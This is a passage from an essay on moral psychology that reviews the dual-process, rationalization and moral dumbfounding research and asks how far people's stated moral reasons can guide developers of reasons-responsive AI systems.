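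The footbridge case poses a genuine conflict, but its utilitarian answer is also the counterintuitive one, so a difference between the verdicts could come from either feature. Kahane's team separated the two by adding dilemmas in which the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. One example is telling a lie to prevent a great harm, which a strict deontologist may forbid but hardly anyone else would. *Cold or calculating?* (Wiech, Kahane and colleagues, 2013) explains that the researchers asked 18 independent judges for their unreflective opinions and counted an answer as intuitive if at least 12 chose it. Scans of 16 people showed that brain activity depended mainly on whether a verdict was intuitive, and much less on whether it was utilitarian. The sample was small, but larger than either of the groups that Greene's team scanned in 2001.

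A person can also reach the utilitarian verdict by caring less about the victim. Gleichgerrcht and Young found that people with low empathic concern were more likely to give utilitarian verdicts (*Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, 2013). In 2015 Kahane and colleagues reported that people who endorse sacrificing one to save several show no greater impartial concern for others, and on some measures show less. In a 2018 paper they therefore split utilitarian attitudes into two dimensions: willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others, and impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Trolley cases measure willingness to harm but provide little evidence about impartial concern.

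The patients fit this interpretation rather well. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues report that people with ventromedial damage often neglect intentions and judge mainly by the outcome, so their judgments of failed attempts to harm people are abnormal. Nobody would want an AI system to neglect intentions in this way. These patients reject a deontological constraint in the footbridge case, but they may do so because they have lost sensitivity to something that matters.

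Hypothetical verdicts may also differ from what people do. Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice would get a painful but non-lethal shock unless they pressed a button to divert it to one mouse. In the version with a real machine and real mice, 16 per cent did not press the button. Among those who only read a description, 34 per cent said they would not press it. Quinlan and Cohen, who describe the experiment, think researchers are too quick to treat such choices as evidence of utilitarian or deontological reasoning. They argue that a single process with a different threshold for acting could explain the same figures. People can also make mistakes, or decide on grounds that belong to neither theory.

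### Habits and plans

In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed a version of the theory that doesn't depend on one process being emotional and the other rational. They borrowed a distinction from research on how animals and machines learn. A *model-free* system learns from experience how good or bad each type of action has been, while a *model-based* system predicts an action's results and evaluates them.

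The model-free rule is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the reward or punishment that has just followed it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the learner changes. After each experience, the stored value moves part of the way towards the latest result. The model-based rule is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

For each possible outcome o, the planner multiplies the probability of o, given the action, by its value U(o), then adds up the results.

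Suppose that Hana, as a small child, pushed other children three times and got a scolding worth −8 each time. With a starting value of 0 and an α of 0.5, the stored value of pushing fell to −4, then −6, then −7. Standing still has a stored value of 0. Now an adult, she sees a cyclist speeding towards a man who is wearing headphones. If she pushes the man aside, he has a 90 per cent chance of a bruise (−1) and a 10 per cent chance of a broken wrist (−10), so the planning rule gives pushing a value of −1.9. If she stands still, the bicycle has an 80 per cent chance of hitting him (−20), which gives −16. She should stand still according to habit, since 0 is better than −7, but push according to planning, since −1.9 is better than −16.

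Planning does better here because the situation is unlike the ones in which Hana formed the habit. But planning depends on her estimates. If the cyclist has already seen the man and the real chance of a collision is only 5 per cent, standing still is worth −1, and pushing is a mistake. Habits can store lessons from many past cases without anyone having to predict what will happen this time.

Cushman uses this contrast to explain the trolley verdicts. People have seen or felt the bad results of pushing and hitting since childhood, so pushing someone carries a strong negative value even when it would save lives. They have no such history with flipping switches. Crockett adds a third system, Pavlovian and partly innate, that makes people recoil from plans involving harm before they have thought them through. These theories help with the problem the response-time studies created, because well-practised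 planning can quickly show that five deaths are worse than one.

But the planning rule isn't utilitarian, because it doesn't specify the values U(o) or require that everyone's life count equally. A planner who considered betrayal a very bad part of an outcome might refuse to betray one friend to benefit several strangers. Indrajeet Patil, Cushman and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who give utilitarian verdicts also tend to reason better about non-moral problems. That makes it more likely that such verdicts involve planning, but it doesn't show whether the planners value the right things.

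### From the psychology to the ethics

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues described their conclusion as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", but Greene later argued that the psychology had ethical implications. The bluntest argument for this would be that deliberation gets things right and utilitarian verdicts come from deliberation, so those verdicts are right. In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020), De Neys rejects both premises. We have already seen the evidence against the second. Against the first, he describes an experiment with arithmetic questions such as whether (32 − 8) / 4 leaves a remainder. When a shortcut gave the correct answer, people with lower cognitive capacity did better, because those with higher capacity more often worked through each step and made mistakes.

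Greene's own argument is more careful, because it debunks only intuitive verdicts on unfamiliar problems. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient and work well in the conditions they suit. Evolution, culture and personal experience shape moral intuitions through trial and error. If none of these has provided adequate experience with a problem, Greene thinks it would take a "cognitive miracle" for intuition to be reliably right about it. He argues that people should rely less on intuition and more on explicit reasoning for such problems.

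In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene suggests that much deontological philosophy rationalizes emotional responses. As an analogy, he imagines a woman who goes on many dates and explains in detail what she liked or disliked about each man, although her ratings depend on their height. One of his real examples is Kant's argument that masturbation is wrong because a person who does it uses himself merely as a means. Greene suspects that Kant started with the disapproval and found the principle afterwards. On this view, a talent for philosophy may only make a person better at what Haidt called post-hoc reasoning.

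Selim Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He considers several arguments from Greene's findings to a conclusion about ethics and thinks the best one is roughly as follows.

1. The emotional processes behind deontological verdicts respond to how personal a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So deontological verdicts, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

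Only the first premise draws on experiments, and Berker thinks the conclusion depends entirely on the second, that it makes no moral difference whether a harm is up close. Brain scans can't establish that premise, and if we already know it's true, we can dismiss the difference between the footbridge and switch cases just by thinking about them. He adds that consequentialist verdicts might be wrong because they leave out features that do matter, and Greene's experiments can't rule this out.

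Berker also doubts the first premise. In a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but doing so will crush a bystander. This harm is personal by the 2001 criteria, yet many people, including deontologists, think it is permissible.

Greene's answer in 2014 grants that science can't produce an ethical conclusion without an ethical premise. He thinks the premise can be one that nearly everybody accepts, while the experiment reveals a surprising fact. If research showed that juries' verdicts depend on the defendant's race, we would need only an uncontroversial moral premise to object, but without the research we might never have known there was anything to object to. Greene's group made a similar discovery about the footbridge case. People are more willing to sacrifice the stranger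 by opening a trapdoor with a switch than by pushing him, even though he dies as a means to saving the others either way. A large international study led by Bence Bago found the same effect of physical force in 2022. Few deontologists would say that the use of physical force matters morally in itself.

This is a good reply, because neither introspection nor Berker's armchair comparison would have revealed that muscle power partly explains people's resistance. But the reply justifies discounting only part of that resistance. Many people still reject using the trapdoor, and force has the strongest effect when the agent intends the harm as a means. Utilitarians and deontologists disagree about whether intention matters, so Greene can't assume both sides consider it irrelevant.

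The argument from unfamiliar problems avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to say which features matter, but whether a problem is familiar depends on how we describe it. Almost nobody has faced a trolley that only a stranger's body can stop, but people have plenty of experience with the results of letting individuals kill whenever they think it will do more good. Also, if quick responses to strange cases deserve little trust, so do the quick utilitarian verdicts that Bago and De Neys recorded. People would still have to do the explicit reasoning that Greene recommends, which might lead them toward or away from utilitarian conclusions.

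### Selective correction

On Greene's view, developers of a reasons-responsive AI should keep human verdicts where experience has trained them and correct them elsewhere. A developer could test for one kind of error by showing people versions of a case that differ only in one feature, such as whether the agent pushes the stranger or opens a trapdoor. If the verdicts change with that feature, and the same people say it shouldn't matter, the system shouldn't learn to respond to it. The system would then follow a slightly idealized version of human reasoning.

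For the other part of the advice, the developer needs to know whose intuitions have had a chance to improve. Most people have told and heard thousands of ordinary lies, so Daniel's instant dislike of a doctor who lies about a scan may draw on a lot of useful experience. But he has probably never seen anyone tell a dying patient a lie that can't be discovered. A hospice nurse may have watched families and patients deal with such lies for twenty years, so her intuition about them should count for more than his.

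AI agents will often be in situations where nobody has that experience. For instance, people know a lot about misleading other people in a negotiation, but very little about one company's software agent misleading another's. If Greene is right, human intuitions will be least reliable in many of the situations that, as Lazar noted, nobody can write rules for in advance.

The theory also suggests that some stated reasons reflect people's motives better than others. Someone who approves of diverting the trolley and says that five deaths are worse than one is probably giving her actual reason, whereas someone who refuses to push and cites the stranger's rights may be explaining a feeling that had another source. But this is a claim about motives. To find out whether the stranger has a right not to be pushed, a developer would still have to examine the arguments for and against it.

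## The defence of moral reasoning: trained intuitions and argument between people

Haidt and Greene both separate moral reasoning from intuition, but Haidt thinks reasoning mostly comes after intuition, while Greene thinks the two often compete. Their critics have defended reasoning in two ways. Some argue that a quick verdict can respond to reasons, so people who explain it afterwards may be describing what moved them. This limits premise 3, the claim that stated reasons mostly follow verdicts that people reached in another way. Others accept that people invent many of their reasons on the spot, but argue that those reasons are useful once other people hear them or the speaker has to act on them. This counts against premise 4, the claim that stated reasons are poor evidence.

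### Quick verdicts with reasoning behind them

Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, accept that intuitions are quick and that people often can't explain them, but argue that people can influence in advance which intuitions they will have.

People can change their automatic moral reactions by changing how they see a situation. A teacher may be angry that a student missed an exam, then feel sympathy when she learns that someone in his family has died. The sympathy is as automatic as the anger was, but she feels it because she asked why he was absent. People can also choose what they expose themselves to. Students who chose a course on racism taught by an African American professor later showed weaker automatic negative attitudes towards African Americans. People can also use this control to avoid their duties. In a 1994 study, people who knew they would be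 asked to help someone preferred to watch an unemotional film about that person.

Pizarro and Bloom grant that such reasoning may be rare, as Haidt could reply, but say that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Someone who has once thought hard about stem-cell research may respond to the subject automatically from then on. A psychologist would then count one episode of reasoning among hundreds of quick verdicts, even though that episode shaped all those verdicts. Pizarro and Bloom also mention people who took a moral stand against those around them, such as children who become vegetarians in meat-eating families. This is weaker evidence, because a strong feeling about animals could also explain the child's choice.

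Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, adds experiments on stereotypes. In one, people listened to an elderly woman called Hilda describe herself, and had to switch off a light bulb whenever it came on. Those who expected to work with Hilda for a cash prize gave less stereotyped descriptions of her than the others and were slower to switch off the bulb, which suggests that they were making an effort to judge her accurately. Fine concludes that controlled thinking can interrupt the step from intuition to judgment.

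She also argues that the effort can become automatic. Monteith and Voils asked people with little prejudice to rate jokes, some of them racist. Those who admitted that their reactions to minorities sometimes fell short of their own standards rated the racist jokes more favourably when distracted. Those who reported no such gap disliked the racist jokes just as much when distracted. Fine suggests that the second group had practised their disapproval until it needed no effort. But the researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so perhaps these people never had a prejudiced reaction to overcome. Much of her other evidence comes from priming studies, and several well-known priming results from those years have since failed to replicate.

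Fine's argument about explanations doesn't depend on these experiments. People misreport the causes of their judgments when they have no access to those causes. If someone's conscious reasoning shaped a judgment, whether just beforehand or years earlier, she may be right to cite it.

*Educated Intuitions* (Sauer, 2014) defends the more general view that moral judgments can be both automatic and rational because people educate their intuitions over time. On this view, post-hoc reasoning can shape later judgments even when it comes too late to affect the one that prompted it. If Hana defends a harsh judgment of a colleague and is embarrassed by how petty her argument sounds, she may react less harshly next time.

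Haidt wasn't persuaded by this kind of proposal. When the psychologist Darcia Narvaez argued that reasoning and intuition should count as equal partners, he replied in *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010) that the partnership is "far from equal". He also saw no justification for the old faith that people can learn to reason well and will behave better as a result. But according to Lacewing, both Haidt and Narvaez understand virtue as a kind of moral expertise, and expertise in other fields often consists of quick judgments that the expert can't fully explain.

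### Skill without a good explanation

In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. When the researchers took them through particular incidents in detail, the nurses identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

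A nurse who can say only that a baby looks wrong may be making a good judgment but explaining it poorly. Even if she judges quickly and struggles to explain why, she is still responding to reasons, because she wouldn't raise the alarm over a healthy baby who lacked those cues. The researchers learned more by asking nurses about specific incidents than by asking how they judged in general. Developers who collect moral justifications could try the same approach.

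Railton (2014) thinks moral intuitions can be skilled in this way. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, he draws on neuroscience to argue that affect, which produces feelings such as unease and approval, is a flexible learning system. Some psychologists instead describe feelings as fixed reactions to situations. On Railton's account, a person's unease can reflect evidence she hasn't yet put into words.

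*The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) summarizes Railton's main example, a fictional defence attorney in a murder trial. She has presented very strong evidence but senses that she isn't reaching the jury. The feeling grows until she drops her usual detached style and speaks from the heart, and she wins. Railton thinks she was drawing on years of experience that she only dimly understood. She wasn't following a habit, since the feeling led her to break one, and she hadn't worked out the new strategy from facts she could list. An invented lawyer can't show that real people have such intuitions, but Greene agrees that research on learning supports the general point. He adds that expert chess players see good moves immediately and don't consider the bad ones that tempt weaker players.

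The philosopher Joshua May makes the stronger claim in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that moral judgment generally involves inference, much of it unconscious. When Ruth reads about the lie the doctor is considering, she takes in that he knows the truth and would intend his patient to believe something false. If he had misread the scan, she would call his false statement a mistake, not a lie. May takes this sensitivity to what people intend and what they bring about as a sign that Ruth has drawn a conclusion from information, even if she didn't notice doing so.

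De Neys describes a similar pattern in arithmetic. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Some people immediately give the correct answer, that the ball costs five cents, but struggle to justify it until they have had time to think. The explanation they then find is a good one, even though it came after the answer.

Haidt might say that May uses the word "inference" too loosely. Haidt already counts intuition as a kind of cognition, so he could agree that Ruth's mind processed information about the doctor's intentions. That part of the dispute is about words. But premise 3 also requires that something other than the stated reason produced the verdict. If Ruth wouldn't have objected without the deception, she is right to cite it as her reason.

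### Learning follows the feedback

The nurses could learn to recognize infection because they eventually found out which babies had one. Greene generalizes from this that a good intuition requires a representative set of cases and a good trainer, meaning feedback that matches the values of whoever will rely on the intuition. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on the ice in Manitoba, which is unlike the cases she learned from. An instructor who doesn't know which fish are worth catching will train her badly even in the right waters.

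Greene's earlier argument about unfamiliar problems mainly concerned the first condition. The second can fail even in familiar situations, because the habit-learning rule works with any reward or punishment, whether or not it has anything to do with right and wrong. If a girl's relatives wince whenever she plays with children of another race, she may learn an unease as quick and as sensitive to cues as a nurse's alarm, but it tracks her relatives' disapproval. Greene expects bad training to be a serious problem in disputes between groups, since each group may simply teach its members its own emotional reactions.

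Feedback can also be one-sided. When a doctor tells dying patients comforting lies, those who never find out thank him rather than complain. After twenty years he may be confident that such lies do no harm, though he has had little chance to learn otherwise. Developers deciding whose intuitions to trust should therefore ask what feedback people got as well as how much experience they have.

So Railton's account of learning doesn't by itself justify trust in any particular intuition. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes this objection and argues that philosophers who appeal to moral intuitions must still give reasons to trust them. Greene says that he and Railton disagree only in emphasis, but he adds that the process that forms an intuition may be flexible, drawing on years of varied experience, while the resulting feeling is rigid at the moment of choice.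 For example, you can overrule your horror at pushing a man off a bridge, but you can't make it go away.

### People argue badly and judge arguments better

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who study reasoning and communication, offer a second defence that doesn't require well-trained intuitions. They argue that humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to exchange arguments with other people. If they are right, we should expect a speaker to behave like the lawyer in Haidt's comparison, looking for reasons on her own side and offering the first one that seems good enough. This is biased and lazy, but it saves effort, because a listener who disagrees will say what is wrong and the speaker then has to answer only that objection. The listener has more reason to be careful, because a bad argument could mislead her.

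In 2016 Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier got people to evaluate their own arguments without knowing it. Participants answered short logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. In one problem, a shop sells apples among other products, and none of the apples are organic. Participants had to decide what follows about the fruit in the shop, and the correct answer is that some of it isn't organic. They then saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and with someone else's answer and argument, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own. Among those who didn't notice, 56 per cent in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the second rejected their own argument.

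Some participants may just have been defending the answer they now believed was theirs. But stubbornness alone wouldn't explain why they were more likely to reject their own argument when its answer was wrong than when it was right. They were better at recognizing a bad argument when they thought it came from someone else.

Moral problems, unlike logic problems, often lack answers that anyone can check. Hana may reject Daniel's argument because it is weak, or because she likes the doctor. The theory also depends on listeners who are inclined to disagree. If everyone already condemns the lie, a weak argument against it may go unchallenged. Still, the theory suggests that developers should give more weight to reasons that opponents have had a chance to challenge. The annotator who called a chatbot's reply snarky was writing in a comment box, where nobody would challenge the reason.

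### Invented reasons that carry information

Fiery Cushman, who proposed the contrast between habits and plans, argues that an invented reason can be useful even if nobody challenges it. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) defines rationalization as acting first and then constructing beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. People often then adopt these beliefs and desires. He thinks this helps because instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to do sensible things without knowing why, and planning needs beliefs and desires.

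Suppose a woman recoils from a snake by instinct and concludes that she did so because she believed snakes are dangerous. She is wrong, since she had no such belief at the time. Cushman calls her explanation a useful fiction because many snakes are dangerous, and she can now use the belief when she chooses where to camp.

She could also have concluded that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain her behaviour just as well. Cushman thinks people avoid such conclusions because rationalization approximates Bayesian inference:

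P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) · P(d, b)

Here a is the action, and d and b are desires and beliefs that might explain it. P(d, b) is how plausible they were beforehand. P(a | d, b) is how likely the action would be if the person had acted on them. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results so they add up to 1 gives the plausibility of each explanation after the action.

Suppose Hana starts work as a buyer for a company and refuses a supplier's gift only because her colleagues refuse gifts. She wants to buy well, and later she wonders why she refused. Before refusing, she would have given a 30 per cent chance that gifts cloud a buyer's judgment, a 2 per cent chance that the gifts are usually stolen, and a 68 per cent chance that neither is true. If she held either belief, she would refuse 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise only 10 per cent. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching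 chance of refusal gives 0.27, 0.018 and 0.068, which add up to 0.356. Dividing 0.27 by this total raises the probability that gifts cloud judgment to about 76 per cent. When another supplier offers her brother a job, no office norm covers the case, but Hana's new belief gives her a reason to be wary.

The result is useful only if her colleagues' norm has a good basis. If they had refused to hire women, Hana could have followed them and used the same arithmetic to become confident that women do the job badly.

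Several commentators raised objections of this kind. In *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), Weinberg and Weinberg argue that Cushman has no evidence that rationalization usually has good results. They expect it to fail in decisions that people make rarely and get little feedback on, such as how to save for retirement. An employee might save little because his older colleagues do, then convince himself that he doesn't need more, without noticing that they have better pensions. Cushman replies that common practices are usually decent guides, even though people have often accepted terrible ones. Someone who tried to work out how to bake bread from first principles would probably make a worse loaf than an apprentice who followed the usual recipe.

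This is a fair defence of learning from custom, but Cushman is defending biological fitness, and he leaves philosophers to decide whether they want that kind of improvement. A practice can help a group thrive by harming outsiders. The philosopher Kyle Stanford, with Thomas and Sarnecka, adds that rationalization sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. If so, a reason can serve someone well without being true.

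Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel object that Cushman's definition overlooks the most familiar kind of rationalization. In their example, a newsagent gives a customer, Dana, $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he shouldn't be selling newspapers if he can't count, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so she keeps the money. If she had seen another customer do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Dana invents her reasons before she acts, and self-interest distorts her search for them. Cushman accepts the criticism and, in his reply, distinguishes self-serving rationalization, which generally makes reasoning worse, from self-benefitting rationalization, which should generally improve it. He leaves open whether the same mechanism produces both. A developer reading only the stated reasons would have trouble telling which kind of rationalization produced them.

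Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer doubt that people rationalize much. In one experiment Cushman cites, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another. Participants came to like the supposed choice more, but by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Cushman also cites Fijian women who avoid certain seafood during pregnancy, and says they are simply following a norm. Dahl and Waltzer point out that most of these women told interviewers they thought the food was risky.

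In one of their own studies of the footbridge case, 81 per cent of participants said it would be wrong to push a man to his death to save five others, and nearly half of these explained that he wasn't involved in the situation. In a second study, the man had tried to kill the five, and only 27 per cent said that pushing him was wrong. The reason people gave in the first study was therefore a good guide to what would change verdicts in the second. This is evidence against premise 3, though it doesn't show that anyone reasoned consciously before answering, since an intuition could also respond to the man's innocence.

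Cushman replies that a random choice between holidays gives people almost nothing to learn from, so his theory predicts a small effect. He adds that rationalization supplies material for reasoning and doesn't have to replace it. Both replies are reasonable, but he acknowledges that experimenters still need to find out how often beneficial rationalization occurs.

### A stated reason commits the speaker

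In another commentary on Cushman's article, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that people rationalize mainly to protect their reputations. They cite evidence that people rationalize less when they have acted in private. On their view, a person who gives a reason tells her listeners that she shares their values, acted on them, and will keep to them. If she later ignores the reason, she looks unreliable. Listeners would have little use for her reasons if they couldn't hold her to them.

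Suppose Daniel and Hana next discuss the case where nobody could ever discover the doctor's lie. Hana can point out that the reason Daniel gave her, that the patient would find out, no longer applies. Daniel could accept that this lie is permissible, or he could add that lying betrays the patient's trust, and Hana could then hold him to that too. If he does neither, he looks inconsistent. So a reason that played no part in his first verdict may influence the next one. That reason could then help a developer predict his later judgments, even though it doesn't explain well why he condemned the first lie.

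People don't always hold themselves to their commitments. Dana could respond to a good objection by looking for another excuse. But someone else could ask whether she would accept that excuse from another customer. If she wouldn't, she would have to defend making an exception for herself.

Having to give reasons can also push people towards whatever their audience will accept. Altay and Mercier cite a study in which asking participants to justify their decisions made those in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and those in the United States less likely to. A developer who asks annotators for justifications may therefore collect verdicts that follow local expectations more closely. In other cases an audience helps. Fine describes an experiment in which a film of a brutal beating made people angry, and they then judged defendants in unrelated negligence cases more harshly.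 Those who expected to explain their judgments to a researcher overcame this effect. The influence of an audience may depend on whether people can guess what it wants to hear.

Premise 4 is therefore too sweeping. A reason someone invents after making a judgment may reveal little about her motives, but it can become better evidence of what matters morally if informed opponents fail to refute it and she sticks to it when doing so is against her interests. Annotators' comments are rarely tested in either way, but an appeal court's published reasons are tested in both to some extent, because lawyers look for weaknesses in them and the court has to apply them in later cases or explain why it won't.

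## Whether people who cannot state a reason lack one

If people reach moral verdicts first and look for reasons afterwards, they should sometimes find none. Haidt thinks this happens, and he illustrates it with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling together in France. One night they agree that sex would be an interesting and fun thing to try. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret brings them closer. Haidt then asks whether it was OK for them to do this.

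In a story Haidt used, a brother and sister have sex using birth control, and neither is hurt. Most people say this was wrong. According to Haidt, they bring up inbreeding, then remember the birth control. They say the siblings will get hurt, although the story rules that out. In the end many admit that they can't explain their verdict, but insist that they "just know it's wrong." Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding and takes it as a sign that the verdict never depended on the reasons, since otherwise people would give it up when the reasons failed. His critics reply that most of these people have good reasons.

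### The original interviews

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, gave the story to about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia. When a student condemned Julie and Mark, an interviewer playing devil's advocate rebutted each reason the student gave, mainly by pointing out that nobody was harmed and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. Later papers report that 20 per cent of the students thought the act was OK at first and 32 per cent at the end. The other 68 per cent still condemned it, but that isn't quite the rate of dumbfounding, because it includes anyone who still had a reason.

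Lund University's psychology department issued the study as a 29-page report, but it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. For almost two decades it was the main evidence for a phenomenon that psychologists and philosophers discussed widely.

Suppose that one student, Nora, says she can't explain her verdict. Perhaps she has no reason, and the story just revolts her. Perhaps she has a reason that she can't put into words, like the nurses who recognized infections before they could say how. Or perhaps she doubts that siblings could do this without damaging their relationship, but the interviewer has disallowed that reason by telling her that no damage occurred. Nora would sound about the same in all three cases. Haidt's interpretation is correct only if she has no reason, or at least if no reason led to her verdict.

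### Reasons the interviewer ruled out

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) describe Cassie, who eats only dolphin-free tuna and refuses a tin from her colleague Bernie because it has no label. Bernie explains that dolphins don't associate with this species, so the tuna must be dolphin-free, but she still refuses. Before calling her unreasonable, we should check that she believes him and has no other objection, such as a rule against accepting gifts from colleagues. Royzman and colleagues thought researchers should make the same checks on people who condemn Julie and Mark.

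They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 to 100. The students mostly accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (an average of 83), but doubted that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one assurance at 40 or lower.

Next they interviewed 28 students, and 21 condemned the act. These students could pick reasons from a list of possible harms, add their own, or choose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. The interviewer then argued that the siblings had consented and taken precautions, and said it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the students changed their verdict. But the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from about 2 to 0.3, and 15 of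 the 21 chose the statement about having no strong reason, nearly all of them after the interviewer's argument.

Up to this point the results look like a successful replication, but at the end the interviewer asked participants whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences. All 21 said they couldn't. Seventeen had earlier given answers that clearly conflicted with this, and when the interviewer pointed out the conflict, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Some couldn't say why they had, but most said they had felt pressure to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible. The interviewer had gotten them to stop giving reasons they still believed.

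This is good evidence that interviewers can disallow reasons, though the sample was small and "no strong reason" is a weaker admission than "no reason". The interviewer also disallowed reasons without answering them. Ten students had said that the act broke a moral rule, and telling them that it did no harm doesn't address that belief, but seven of them still chose the statement about having no strong reason.

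In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really lacked a reason. They surveyed 53 students, 36 of whom condemned the act. Four weeks later, the students said whether they could believe the assurances. They also chose whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone, or wrong even if it harms nobody. The researchers counted students as lacking a supporting reason only if they believed the assurances and thought harmless violations acceptable. Fourteen students met both conditions, but ten of them had approved of the act.

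The researchers interviewed the remaining four. One changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only been reporting what most people think. The fourth admitted that his answers conflicted but couldn't or wouldn't change any of them. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53. This slightly understates the rate, because 17 of the 53 had approved of the act and had no condemnation to defend.

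The estimate depends heavily on whether a broken norm counts as a reason. Haidt's team classed remarks such as "It's just wrong to do that!" as unsupported declarations. Royzman and colleagues found that students who wrote such remarks were more likely than others to think norm violations inherently wrong, so the remarks may be short for "incest is wrong, and this is incest." Few people would have a ready answer if an interviewer asked why anybody should accept a rule against incest, but the same is true of why anybody should care about harm.

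The original interviewers had a narrow view of what counts as a reason, even outside morality. In another task, they dipped a sterilized cockroach into a glass of juice and invited students to drink it. If a student still refused after hearing that the juice carried no risk of disease, they treated the student as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues object that the drink would be unpleasant, and that this is as good a reason to refuse it as pain is to refuse a mild electric shock. They also point out that the questionnaire for Haidt's later Moral Foundations Theory measures concern for purity partly by asking whether people should avoid disgusting acts that harm nobody. So when interviewers told students that disgust doesn't make an act wrong, they may have ruled out what Haidt would now call a moral reason.

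### Harm that could have happened

Even someone who accepts every assurance in the story can object that Julie and Mark took a risk. We blame a drunk driver even if he gets home safely, because he could have killed someone. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong proposed in 2019 that many people condemn the siblings on similar grounds. An interviewer who replies that nobody got hurt doesn't answer this objection, because Julie and Mark couldn't have known how things would turn out.

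In their first experiment, 238 people judged a version in which Julie and Mark are first cousins, meant to make the verdicts less lopsided. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have caused harm, the more wrong they judged it (r = 0.64). The correlation was 0.42 for a story about Jennifer, a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats flesh from a donated body. But in a second experiment, disgust also correlated strongly with both the verdicts and the perceived risk, so these data can't show whether disgust or perceived risk affects the verdict.

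The third experiment, with 636 people, tests this more directly. Some participants read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the cousins' contraception failing or their family finding out. The others read about three neutral changes, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Those who read about the risks rated the cousins' behaviour as more wrong, at 5.04 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.57 for the others. For Jennifer, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11.

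So thinking about risk can make people judge these acts more harshly, and it could have been Nora's reason, but the experiments don't show that it was. The effect was small, and the people who read about Switzerland still put the cousins above the middle of the scale. They may have thought of the risks unprompted, had some other reason, or had none. Stanley and his colleagues also didn't challenge anyone to defend a verdict, so nobody in their experiments had a chance to be dumbfounded.

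### Having a reason and judging by it

Cillian McHugh, a psychologist at the University of Limerick, has led most of the recent research defending dumbfounding. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) repeated the original interviews and developed a computer version. Participants judge the act and read arguments against the usual reasons for condemning it. They then read that the behaviour harmed nobody and are asked how there can be anything wrong with it. They can answer that there is nothing wrong, that it is wrong but they can't think of a reason, or that it is wrong and they can provide a valid reason. McHugh's team counts those who choose the second answer as dumbfounded. In two samples, 20 and 16 per cent chose it. The rates rose to 32 and 24 per cent when the researchers also counted people who typed unsupported declarations.

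McHugh, McGann and colleagues object in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that Royzman's team treated people's agreement with a reason as proof that they had based their judgment on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John agrees, and adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded. Pat endorses this reason, saying "Yeah exactly!", but he had already decided to stay at home before hearing it.

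The same could be true of people who doubt that Julie and Mark escaped harm. In 2014 Gray, Schein and Ward found that people quickly and automatically see harm in acts they consider wrong, even when a story describes no victim. Royzman's students reported their doubts after giving their verdicts, so the verdicts may have produced the doubts. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but say it doesn't matter, because someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason to disapprove, however she came to expect it. They are right that she has a reason, but premise 3 is about what produced her verdict, and their studies don't refute Haidt's view of that.

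McHugh and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. They would attribute a verdict to harm or to a norm only if the participant had mentioned that reason when asked to explain her verdict and also agreed with it when it was offered. They tested 110 people, 20 of whom said they couldn't think of a reason. By Royzman's criteria, only 14 of the 110 lacked a supporting reason, and none of those 14 were dumbfounded. By the stricter test, 52 had no reason the researchers could credit, and eight of those were dumbfounded.

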